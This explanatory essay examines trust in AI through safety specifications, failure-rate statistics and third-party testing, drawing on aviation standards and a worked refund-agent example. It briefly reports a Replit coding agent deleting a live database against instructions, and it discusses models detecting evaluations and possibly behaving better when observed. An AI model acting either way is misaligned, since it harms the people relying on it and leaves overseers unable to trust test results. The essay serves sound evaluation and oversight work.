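# Safety and Reliability as a Standard for Trusting AI: Specifications, Failure Rates and Third-Party Testing

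## Safety and reliability as grounds for trusting an AI system

One way to decide when to trust an AI system is to hold it to safety and reliability standards, much as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. Someone writes down what the system must and must not do, someone measures how often it breaks those rules, and outsiders try to make it fail. People then trust it as far as the results warrant, for the uses the tests covered.

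Aviation has taken this approach furthest. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite that target among the engineering practices they want to carry over to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or making payments. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the public would never have come to trust aeroplanes without safety management of this kind. Trust can also rest on observed effects alone. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for most of a century without knowing how it worked.

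AI has no comparable record yet. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that AI systems had generally become more reliable, but that no combination of methods ensured they were reliable enough for critical domains.

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 26.7% of them raised unreliability as a concern, more than raised jobs and the economy (22.3%) or the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). In a separate count, which covered anything people said during the interview, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of that group had seen it first-hand. All the respondents were active Claude users, Claude sorted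 their answers, and most people named more than one concern. Concern about jobs also predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern did. The survey is good evidence that unreliability is a common complaint among people who use AI, but much weaker evidence about what the wider public fears most.

Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

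### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, so people can trust something that isn't trustworthy. Reliance is a form of conduct. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry adopts, to rely on something is to plan on its happening, and a person can do that while doubting that it will. Lawyers seem to rely on AI in this way. Nearly half of those Anthropic interviewed had experienced its unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefit to their decisions.

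Researchers who study how people use AI advice measure trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as behaviour, namely whether people accept or reject the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the two because people may trust a system merely for tending to agree with them, and then rely on it more whether or not it is right. Even if an adviser has earned trust by being right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts all its advice will go wrong five times, and can't tell from the average which five.

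Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust machines or only rely on them. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. On her view, trust involves counting on another's goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes from this that AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust, because they have no goodwill. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on both artefacts and other people, but no such agreement about trust. Risk-assessment views differ from Baier's in holding that trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that these views erase the difference between trust and reliance.

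The proposal to base trust on measured safety and reliability plainly treats trust as risk assessment. Baier's followers could replace "trust" with "rely on" throughout and lose little of practical use, since a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know how often the tool will be wrong, whichever word it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also observes that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less they trust them. That loss of trust matters between friends, but monitoring a machine is the ordinary way to find out whether it works.

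Motives still matter in one respect. The same entry describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. His conduct is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he behaved that way. They could also reasonably wonder how he would behave if that reason went away. Any record of good behaviour leaves the same doubt when the causes of the behaviour are unknown.

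### Other grounds for trust

The developer of an AI system knows it better than anyone and has usually tested it most, but also has a product to sell, so a buyer has reason not to rely on the developer's word alone. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, can give little detail about how the tests reached their results.

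Capability scores are another common basis for trust. They are a reasonable starting point, because a system that cannot do a task at all cannot do it reliably, but an average score leaves out a lot. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They cite, among other cases, a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live business database despite instructions forbidding it.

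Other people want an explanation of how the model works. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can predict which untried loads would bring it down, and a doctor who could follow how a model reached a diagnosis might catch a mistake that no test had covered. Critics reply that requiring medical models to be interpretable makes them less accurate and so leads to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this objection. With large general-purpose models, there is less of a choice than this debate implies, because even the developers often cannot meaningfully explain the models' behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues note.

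Confidence in a model's values would be most useful in situations that tests do not cover, because a model with a settled aversion to causing harm should avoid it there too. But evidence about a model's values is hard to get. Most of it comes from observing what the model does, so trust based on values tends to depend on measurement as well. Values and explanations are perhaps best seen as supplements to measurement, because they can give a reason to expect that a measured failure rate will hold in untested conditions.

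### What safety and reliability mean

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus whatever they are used with, such as a chat window, filters, or tools that can send money or delete files. A test result for one may be weak evidence about the other, because the same model can be harmless as a drafting aid and dangerous when it has access to a bank account.

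In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a reliable system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A system can be either without being the other. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for about four decades, illustrates this in Communications of the ACM with a gun. When someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, the gun is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, it is just as reliable but no longer safe. She also describes a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while polluting the land around it.

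An AI system can be reliable without being safe, as when a chatbot writes a persuasive scam email whenever someone asks for one. A chatbot that declines half of all legitimate questions is unreliable but, for most purposes, safe. When the task itself carries danger, unreliability is also a safety problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

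Safety engineers add that accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification, because of the way the components interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI practitioners routinely overlook this. For example, guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Dobbe concludes that no AI model can be safe in isolation, and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because people can specify and test a general-purpose model inside a narrow system that firmly limits what it can access or change.

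Leveson would not be satisfied with a measured failure rate either. She has read hundreds of accident reports, and virtually every one concerned a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. Much of her criticism is of estimates that engineers calculate from the failure rates of separate parts, assuming that the parts fail independently. That criticism does not apply to a count of the whole system's failures in real use. Her other objection, that testing can only compare a system with its requirements, is harder to answer. Nearly all the software accidents she has studied came from unsafe requirements, and a system could pass every test of a bad specification and still hurt people.

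### Counting failures

A system fails when it does something its specification forbids or omits something the specification requires. A grader, which may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. When failures are rare, even a good grader's mistakes can distort the count. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags one sound response in 1,000. In a batch of 10,000 responses, the grader will then flag about ten sound responses and one real failure.

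The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. It means little until someone states the unit, such as a response, a conversation, a task, a user or an hour. A system that fails once in every 10,000 responses has a success rate of 99.99%, but if it gives 10 million responses a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A person who gets 20 responses a day from this system gets 7,300 in a year, and so has about a 52% chance of meeting at least one failure in that time.

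| Unit | Responses in one unit | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 0.01% |
| Short conversation | 10 | 0.1% |
| Long agent task | 200 | 2% |
| One person's year | 7,300 | 52% |

A developer might quote the top row and a critic the bottom one, but both rows describe the same system. To bring the yearly figure for one person below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 726,000 responses. Even then, the service as a whole would fail about 14 times a day.

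The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real ones often aren't. If failures came in runs of ten, with each run affecting a single user, the daily total would still be 1,000, but only about 7% of users would encounter any failures in a year, and each of them would encounter at least ten.

The choice of denominator can also hide a problem. If all of this system's failures occur in answers about drug doses, and those answers make up one in 100 responses, then the failure rate for dose questions is one in 100, even though the overall rate is still one in 10,000.

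The calculations above count all failures equally, although some are worse than others. Severity classes grade failures by how bad they are, which separates a misspelt name from a deleted database. The aviation target above covers only catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the frequency of violations by their severity, which they weight at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%, but few buyers would be indifferent between the two. Partly for this kind of reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average and treat any decline in it separately.

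### Looking for failures

Ordinary users may not provoke every failure, so red teams deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules to find weaknesses before others do. Because red teams choose their inputs for this purpose, their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails in everyday use. A third-party test is run by an organisation that neither built nor sells the system. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the developer did not, but what they can learn depends on the terms of access the company sets.

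Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and this ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. In one evaluation, the reasoning text that OpenAI's o3 model generated before its answer included the possibility that its odd assignment was a test. If a model behaves better under observation, the measured failure rate will be too low, and evaluators cannot tell from the test alone by how much. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that researchers "are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings that the models take to be unobserved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize from test results to other settings. He nevertheless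 thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

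## What a safety specification should contain

A safety specification states what a system must and must not do, under which conditions, how often it may fail, and how people can check that it complies. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent run its refund chat, look up orders and send money back. If the retailer advertises the agent as "99.99% safe", nobody can show that the claim is false, because the retailer hasn't said which version it tested, on which customers, or what it counted as unsafe.

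Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim should hold) and documented evidence. Dividing these into eight smaller elements helps, because a document can appear to cover all three and still omit details such as who graded the outputs.

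### The system and its operating conditions

A specification has to identify the system and its version. For the refund agent, that means the model, the retailer's written instructions, the refund policy, and the agent's tools and permissions. Pan and colleagues point out that a change to any of these can undermine an otherwise capable model, and they want measured results for the exact configuration in use. If a retailer names only the model, it can blame any reported failure on instructions it has since changed.

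A safety specification should state the intended use and operating conditions because a failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, and a different set can give a different rate. In standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, the engineering body SAE International calls the conditions that a driving feature is designed to handle its operational design domain. These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic.

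A domain can be defined precisely. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's attention, originally allowed the feature only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Regulators later raised the speed limit to 130 km/h, and evidence gathered at 60 km/h could not have shown whether that was safe. SAE's levels also cover what happens at the edge of the domain, where a Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over and a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

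The refund agent's domain might be text chats in English with logged-in customers about orders from the past 90 days. A car can measure its speed, but the agent has to infer from a customer's wording whether a request falls within these limits, and it will sometimes fail to detect one that doesn't. The specification should therefore require the agent to hand requests outside its domain to staff, and count a missed hand-off as a failure.

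### Forbidden outcomes and tolerable rates

Testers need a list of forbidden outcomes, graded by severity, because a single limit for all failures would be too strict for misspelt names or too lax for stolen money. For an agent that talks to customers, the list should cover its statements as well as its payments. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

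Aviation regulators tie each severity class to a tolerable failure rate. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US circular on the safety of aircraft systems, has five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". Major failures must be remote, hazardous ones extremely remote, and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. European guidance, as restated by the training firm Sassofia (2024), describes an extremely improbable failure as one so unlikely that it is not expected during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The FAA's target for such failures is one in a billion per flight hour (1 × 10⁻⁹), according to the encyclopedia entry *AC 25.1309-1*.

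Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a rough calculation. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth came from faults in aircraft systems, so regulators allowed new designs one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which set the target for each condition at one in a billion hours. An aircraft that only just met the target on all 100 would still have a catastrophic system failure once in ten million hours.

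The FAA also defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the failure is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

Factories and refineries rely on safety equipment such as valves that close when pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for this equipment, each a band of tolerable failure rates. According to the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, the limits are per demand for equipment that has to act at most once a year, and per hour for equipment that has to act more often. The table's per-demand figures and risk-reduction factors come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and its hourly figures come from a technical poster by PR electronics. Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one.

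| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of failure per hour | Risk reduction (per-demand scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

The two scales roughly agree for equipment that acts once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a valve that acts once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 88 million hours, which is close to the maximum hourly failure rate for level 4.

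A busy system can have a low failure rate per use and still fail often per hour. A limit of one unauthorised refund per 10,000 conversations matches the level 4 ceiling for failures per use. An agent that holds 2,000 conversations a day would reach that limit with one unauthorised refund every five days, or about 0.008 an hour, which is more than 800 times the hourly ceiling for level 1. A wrong refund does far less harm than an explosion, so the retailer may reasonably accept this rate, but it can't advertise the agent as equivalent to level 4.

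A tolerable rate also needs a confidence level, because small tests often find no failures. A run of 100 conversations without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. To claim that it meets a limit "at 95% confidence", the retailer has to show that the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at that level, is below the limit.

### Attackers, graders and expiry

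A failure rate measured among ordinary customers is little help in estimating the risk of fraud. Someone who discovers a sentence that makes the agent pay out will use it repeatedly, and no average over past conversations can predict how often. The specification therefore needs a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and how. Without one, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a tester can call the agent broken because an employee used the database password to bypass it.

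Threat models seem to be rare in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. It also finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for general-purpose systems, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. Anticipating misuse is far easier for a narrow system, such as a refund agent with three tools.

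The measurement procedure has to be exact enough for someone else to repeat. Repeatability is part of the definition of testing in the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's outline for a future international standard.

Even for simple hardware, the procedure can change the answer a good deal. In a worked example, The 61508 Association initially calculates that a pressure-protection system made of sensors, a logic unit and shut-off valves reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor falls to 717 with a larger allowance for sensor failures that share a cause, and to 295 with a further allowance for annual inspections that miss some faults. The equipment is the same each time and stays within level 2, but the final factor implies more than two and a half times as many failures as the first.

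With AI, the grader adds another source of variation. Suppose a customer falsely says that a parcel never arrived, and the retailer's policy requires the agent to accept a customer's first such claim. One grader will record an unauthorised refund and another a correct one, unless the specification states how to grade the case. The specification also has to state how to grade caution. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the matter to a person.

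Test results go out of date, so a specification should list the events that invalidate them. NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound, and those for AI especially so, because a system's environment can change and some systems keep learning. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change. If nobody names these events in advance, the developer, who has an obvious interest in keeping the old result, decides after each update whether it still counts.

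Monitoring can show whether the failure rate in real use matches the rate found in testing, but only if the operator records how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions when cars from four companies left self-driving mode during road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by the number of these events than by events per mile.

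Incident reporting rules set out who must be told about a failure and how soon. Outside checking gives people with no stake in the product enough access to repeat the measurement. Without it, a company that controls both the logs and the failure count can report zero failures, and nobody else can check the claim.

### What existing documents contain

Several documents already serve as partial specifications for AI systems, and each of them lacks some of the eight elements.

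OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is strongest on forbidden conduct. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A chain of command determines whose instructions take priority. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged, but noted that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level of authority to a level that users can override.

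The new Spec also has the beginnings of a threat model, since it lists manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures that originate with the model. It requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This rule should help testers, because a model that followed it would be less likely to behave differently under test.

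The Model Spec doesn't set a tolerable failure rate. It also doesn't describe a particular model version. The edition from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), covered all the models that power the company's products. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. So when a model breaks one of the rules, the failure doesn't contradict anything OpenAI has claimed.

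Limits might fit more naturally in frontier safety frameworks, in which AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

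All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for large decisions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

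The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than they do. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the risk-management proposal behind the criteria, so a company that disputes those criteria can also dispute the scores. The vague wording is harder to dispute, because Stelling and colleagues quote it for every score. They also note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That law may give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to violate.

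The EU asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm have to define quantifiable risk tiers, add safety margins for uncertainty, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. But the developers choose the tiers themselves and may estimate likelihood and severity in words instead of numbers.

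The Code is better on the elements that apply after release. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change. They must give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including variants with minimal safety constraints, unless an equally safe model is available. They must also report serious incidents to regulators by fixed deadlines, for example within two days when critical infrastructure is affected. These requirements would not help much with the refund agent, whose failures are too small and local to fall under the Code.

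Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a number. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metric they used. They must also make the system robust against errors and attacks. But the article sets no minimum accuracy, and a provider could satisfy the declaration with a single average that mixes trivial mistakes with serious ones. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 December 2027.

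NIST defines terms for testing but leaves others to set the limits. Its outline distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A good validation should therefore catch the unsafe requirements that worry Leveson. NIST deliberately prescribes no specific test methods because it says the field is changing too fast. It has since published another draft, which Pan and colleagues describe as a four-stage method, from stating objectives to questioning the evidence.

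| Document | Elements it contains | Elements it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Forbidden conduct; sources of risk | Tolerable rates; a named version; conditions that void a result |
| Company safety frameworks | Catastrophic risks; planned safeguards | Measurable risk tolerance; in most, independent oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers; review triggers; incident deadlines; outside evaluators | Fixed numerical limits; everyday failures |
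| Article 15, EU AI Act | Declared accuracy and metric; robustness to attack | A required level; severity classes; a confidence level |
| NIST's outline | Definitions; what makes a test valid and repeatable | Forbidden outcomes; limits; specific methods |

### Numerical limits and principles

These differences reflect a dispute over how far a specification should rely on numbers. The case for numbers is that they let an outsider prove a developer wrong. If the limit is one unauthorised refund per 10,000 conversations and a fair test finds 12 in 20,000, the agent has failed, however good its stated values. Stelling and colleagues point out that explicit limits also make it obvious when a company lowers its standards.

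But a numerical limit covers only the harms somebody thought to list. The refund agent could stay within every limit while pressing distressed customers to accept store credit instead of the money they were owed. Limits can also reward the wrong behaviour, since an agent that refuses every refund will never make an unauthorised one. OpenAI's case for judgement starts from situations like these, which the people who wrote the instructions did not foresee.

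Defenders of numerical limits can partly answer this by pairing each limit with an opposing one, so that the agent also fails if it rejects too many valid requests. They can also tell graders to flag anything harmful, listed or not, and count what the graders flag. The retailer would still learn of a new kind of harm only after it had occurred at least once. That is tolerable for refunds, because the retailer can apologise and pay, but it would be a poor way to learn about irreversible harms.

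A developer can justify almost any conduct under a set of principles. In the Model Spec, minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). After an accident, a developer can always argue that the consequences were not foreseeable. The five values also frequently conflict, as thezvi observes, and many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model should ask about a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation before ordering. Few people would disagree, so the example does little to show what the model should do when avoiding harm conflicts with respecting a user's wishes.

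People who favour principles can reply that conduct can be tested against a principle too. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes collecting prompts to test how well the company's models follow each principle, and OpenAI could also publish the share of responses that independent graders consider a breach. The principle would then have a unit, a rate and a grader, but the graders would have to agree. If two of them disagree about one conversation in 20, their verdicts can't support a claim of fewer than one breach in 10,000. NIST accepts that some requirements will never become testable criteria.

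Aviation combines the two approaches. The FAA has said that its numerical values supplement engineering judgement and do not replace it. It also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

A similar division seems right for an AI system with a narrow job. Whether the retailer may release the agent should depend on numbers, while principles should guide the agent and its graders in cases that the list doesn't cover. The surrounding software should block any outcome that is unacceptable however rarely it occurs. This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose specification has to rely more on principles because nobody could list all its possible harms. Even so, a principle is only a design aim, and gives users little reason to trust the system, until someone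 has a way to grade conduct against it.

### A specification for a refund agent

The retailer's specification could fit on a page. The figures here are illustrative.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Refund agent 3.2: a named and dated model release, instructions version 14, and the refund policy of 1 November 2026. The order tool shows only the logged-in customer's orders. The payment tool rejects any refund above $200 or to any account other than the one that paid. A third tool hands the chat to staff. |
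| Intended use and conditions | Text chat in English with logged-in customers, about orders from the past 90 days. The agent hands everything else to staff. |
| Forbidden outcomes | *Severe:* sends money to the wrong account, or reveals another customer's data. *Serious:* makes an unauthorised refund, meaning one that the policy does not allow on the facts in the order record and the chat. *Minor:* refuses a refund that the policy allows, misstates the policy, or misses a required hand-off. *Unlisted:* does anything else that a grader considers harmful. The safety manager then assigns it to a class. |
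| Tolerable rates | *Severe:* none. One confirmed case suspends the agent. *Serious:* fewer than 1 unauthorised refund per 10,000 conversations, at 95% confidence. *Minor:* fewer than 1 wrongful refusal per 100 valid requests, and fewer than 1 other minor failure per 100 conversations, both at 95% confidence. |
| Threat model | Customers who lie, who paste in text written to override the agent's instructions, or who open many accounts; strangers with a stolen password. Staff and anyone able to alter the model are out of scope. A red team tries these attacks separately, and its attempts do not count towards the rates above. |
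| Measurement and grader | The retailer fixes the number of conversations in advance and draws them at random from a live trial, in which staff approve each payment before it goes out. Graders count the payments that the agent attempted. Two trained graders work without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. The retailer publishes how often they disagreed. |
| Conditions that void the result | Any change to the model, instructions, policy or tools; a new language or country; the passing of six months. |
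| Monitoring, reporting and outside checking | Staff grade 200 randomly chosen payments a week and log the total number of conversations. The payment tool stops when a day's refunds exceed twice the usual amount. The retailer tells affected customers about a severe failure within 72 hours. An outside tester with access to the logs repeats the measurement every year and publishes the result. |

At 2,000 conversations a day, the main limit allows 73 unauthorised refunds a year. None can exceed $200, so together they would cost at most $14,600. The retailer can compare that sum with what its human staff lose through mistakes. If one conversation in five ends in a payment, the same limit equals one unauthorised refund per 2,000 payments.

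The specification sets no tolerable rate for severe failures, because proving a sufficiently low rate would take the retailer an impractically long test. Instead, the tools block most of these failures, and testers can check the blocks by requesting a forbidden payment or another customer's order. This follows Pan and colleagues' advice to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restrict its authority like that of an untrusted account.

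Grading would be the main expense. The claim about unauthorised refunds requires about 30,000 conversations with no failures, and if two graders each spend two minutes on every conversation, they will need 2,000 hours in total. For this claim, they can skip conversations in which the agent attempted no payment, which cuts the work to about 400 hours if one conversation in five involves a payment. The trial would still take 15 days, because the retailer has to wait for 30,000 conversations to arrive. If its supplier updates the model every week, an update will void the test before it finishes, so the retailer will have to insist on a fixed version or settle for a weaker claim.

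## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

The retailer wants to show that its refund agent makes fewer than 1 unauthorised refund per 10,000 conversations. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and conversations fail independently of one another, then *n* conversations in a row will go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an agent that only just breaks the limit should have no more than a 5% chance of coming through the trial clean. The smallest adequate trial therefore solves

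(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so the trial needs about 3/*p* conversations. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, for studies in which nothing had gone wrong. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 the exact answer is 29,956, hence the specification's figure of about 30,000. The same rule puts the upper confidence bound after *n* clean tests at about 3/*n*.

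The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many trials. If many retailers ran this trial on agents that fail at a rate of exactly one in 10,000 conversations, about 5% would see no failures and wrongly approve their agents. An agent that has no failures in the trial doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable such agents tend to be.

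The claim can survive a few failures if the trial is longer.

| Unauthorised refunds seen | Conversations needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Days at 2,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 24 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 32 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 53 |

The retailer has to choose a row before it starts the trial. Suppose it plans for 30,000 conversations, sees one failure, and continues to 47,400 in the hope of seeing no more. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the retailer extends the trial after every failure, that probability rises further.

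Good agents also often fail short trials. An agent that fails once in 20,000 conversations has half the failure rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure. The same agent would have a 57% chance of passing a trial of 105,100 conversations that allows up to five failures. A retailer that expects its agent's failure rate to be only slightly below the limit should therefore plan for the longer trial, or it will probably reject an agent that complies.

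### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Showing that a new version fails less often than the old one takes far more data than showing that a single version's failure rate is below some limit, because both rates are uncertain and the gap between them may be small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates both requirements for benchmarks of harmful requests. To support a claim that a model responds harmfully to less than 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts with no harmful responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model has halved a 1% rate, the tester needs 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance of detecting that improvement is only 23%. None of the eight test suites that Kaur examined reached 80%, and the largest, with 2,100 questions, reached 59%.

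Detecting a drop in the refund agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would take about 370,000 conversations with each version, which together make up a year of the retailer's traffic. If a supplier announces that an update has halved the rate of a rare failure, the customer should ask how many failures the supplier counted before and after the update.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark scores close to 100% can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and that measuring failure rates this low with tight bounds takes a prohibitive number of runs. By the rule of three, a claim of 99.9% reliability needs 3,000 runs without a failure, while a claim of 99.999% needs 300,000.

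### What a clean result is worth

From a confidence bound, a reader learns which failure rates the results make implausible, but not how far to revise an earlier opinion. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur takes a risky system to be one that fails at some rate *p*, and an acceptable one to fail half as often. The ratio for *n* clean tests is then

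[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so the odds that the model is risky fall about fourteenfold. With a risky rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who had put the chance that the model was risky at 50% would lower it only to 44%. The confidence bound leads to a similar conclusion. If there are no failures in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174, and a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass such a test 59% of the time.

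Kaur then asks how rare a failure has to be before testing for it becomes impractical. If the tester can run at most *N* tests and wants a clean result to cut the odds by a factor of *k*, the lowest failure rate they can test for is about 2 ln *k* / *N*. With 100,000 tests and a factor of two, that rate is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for lower rates, people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

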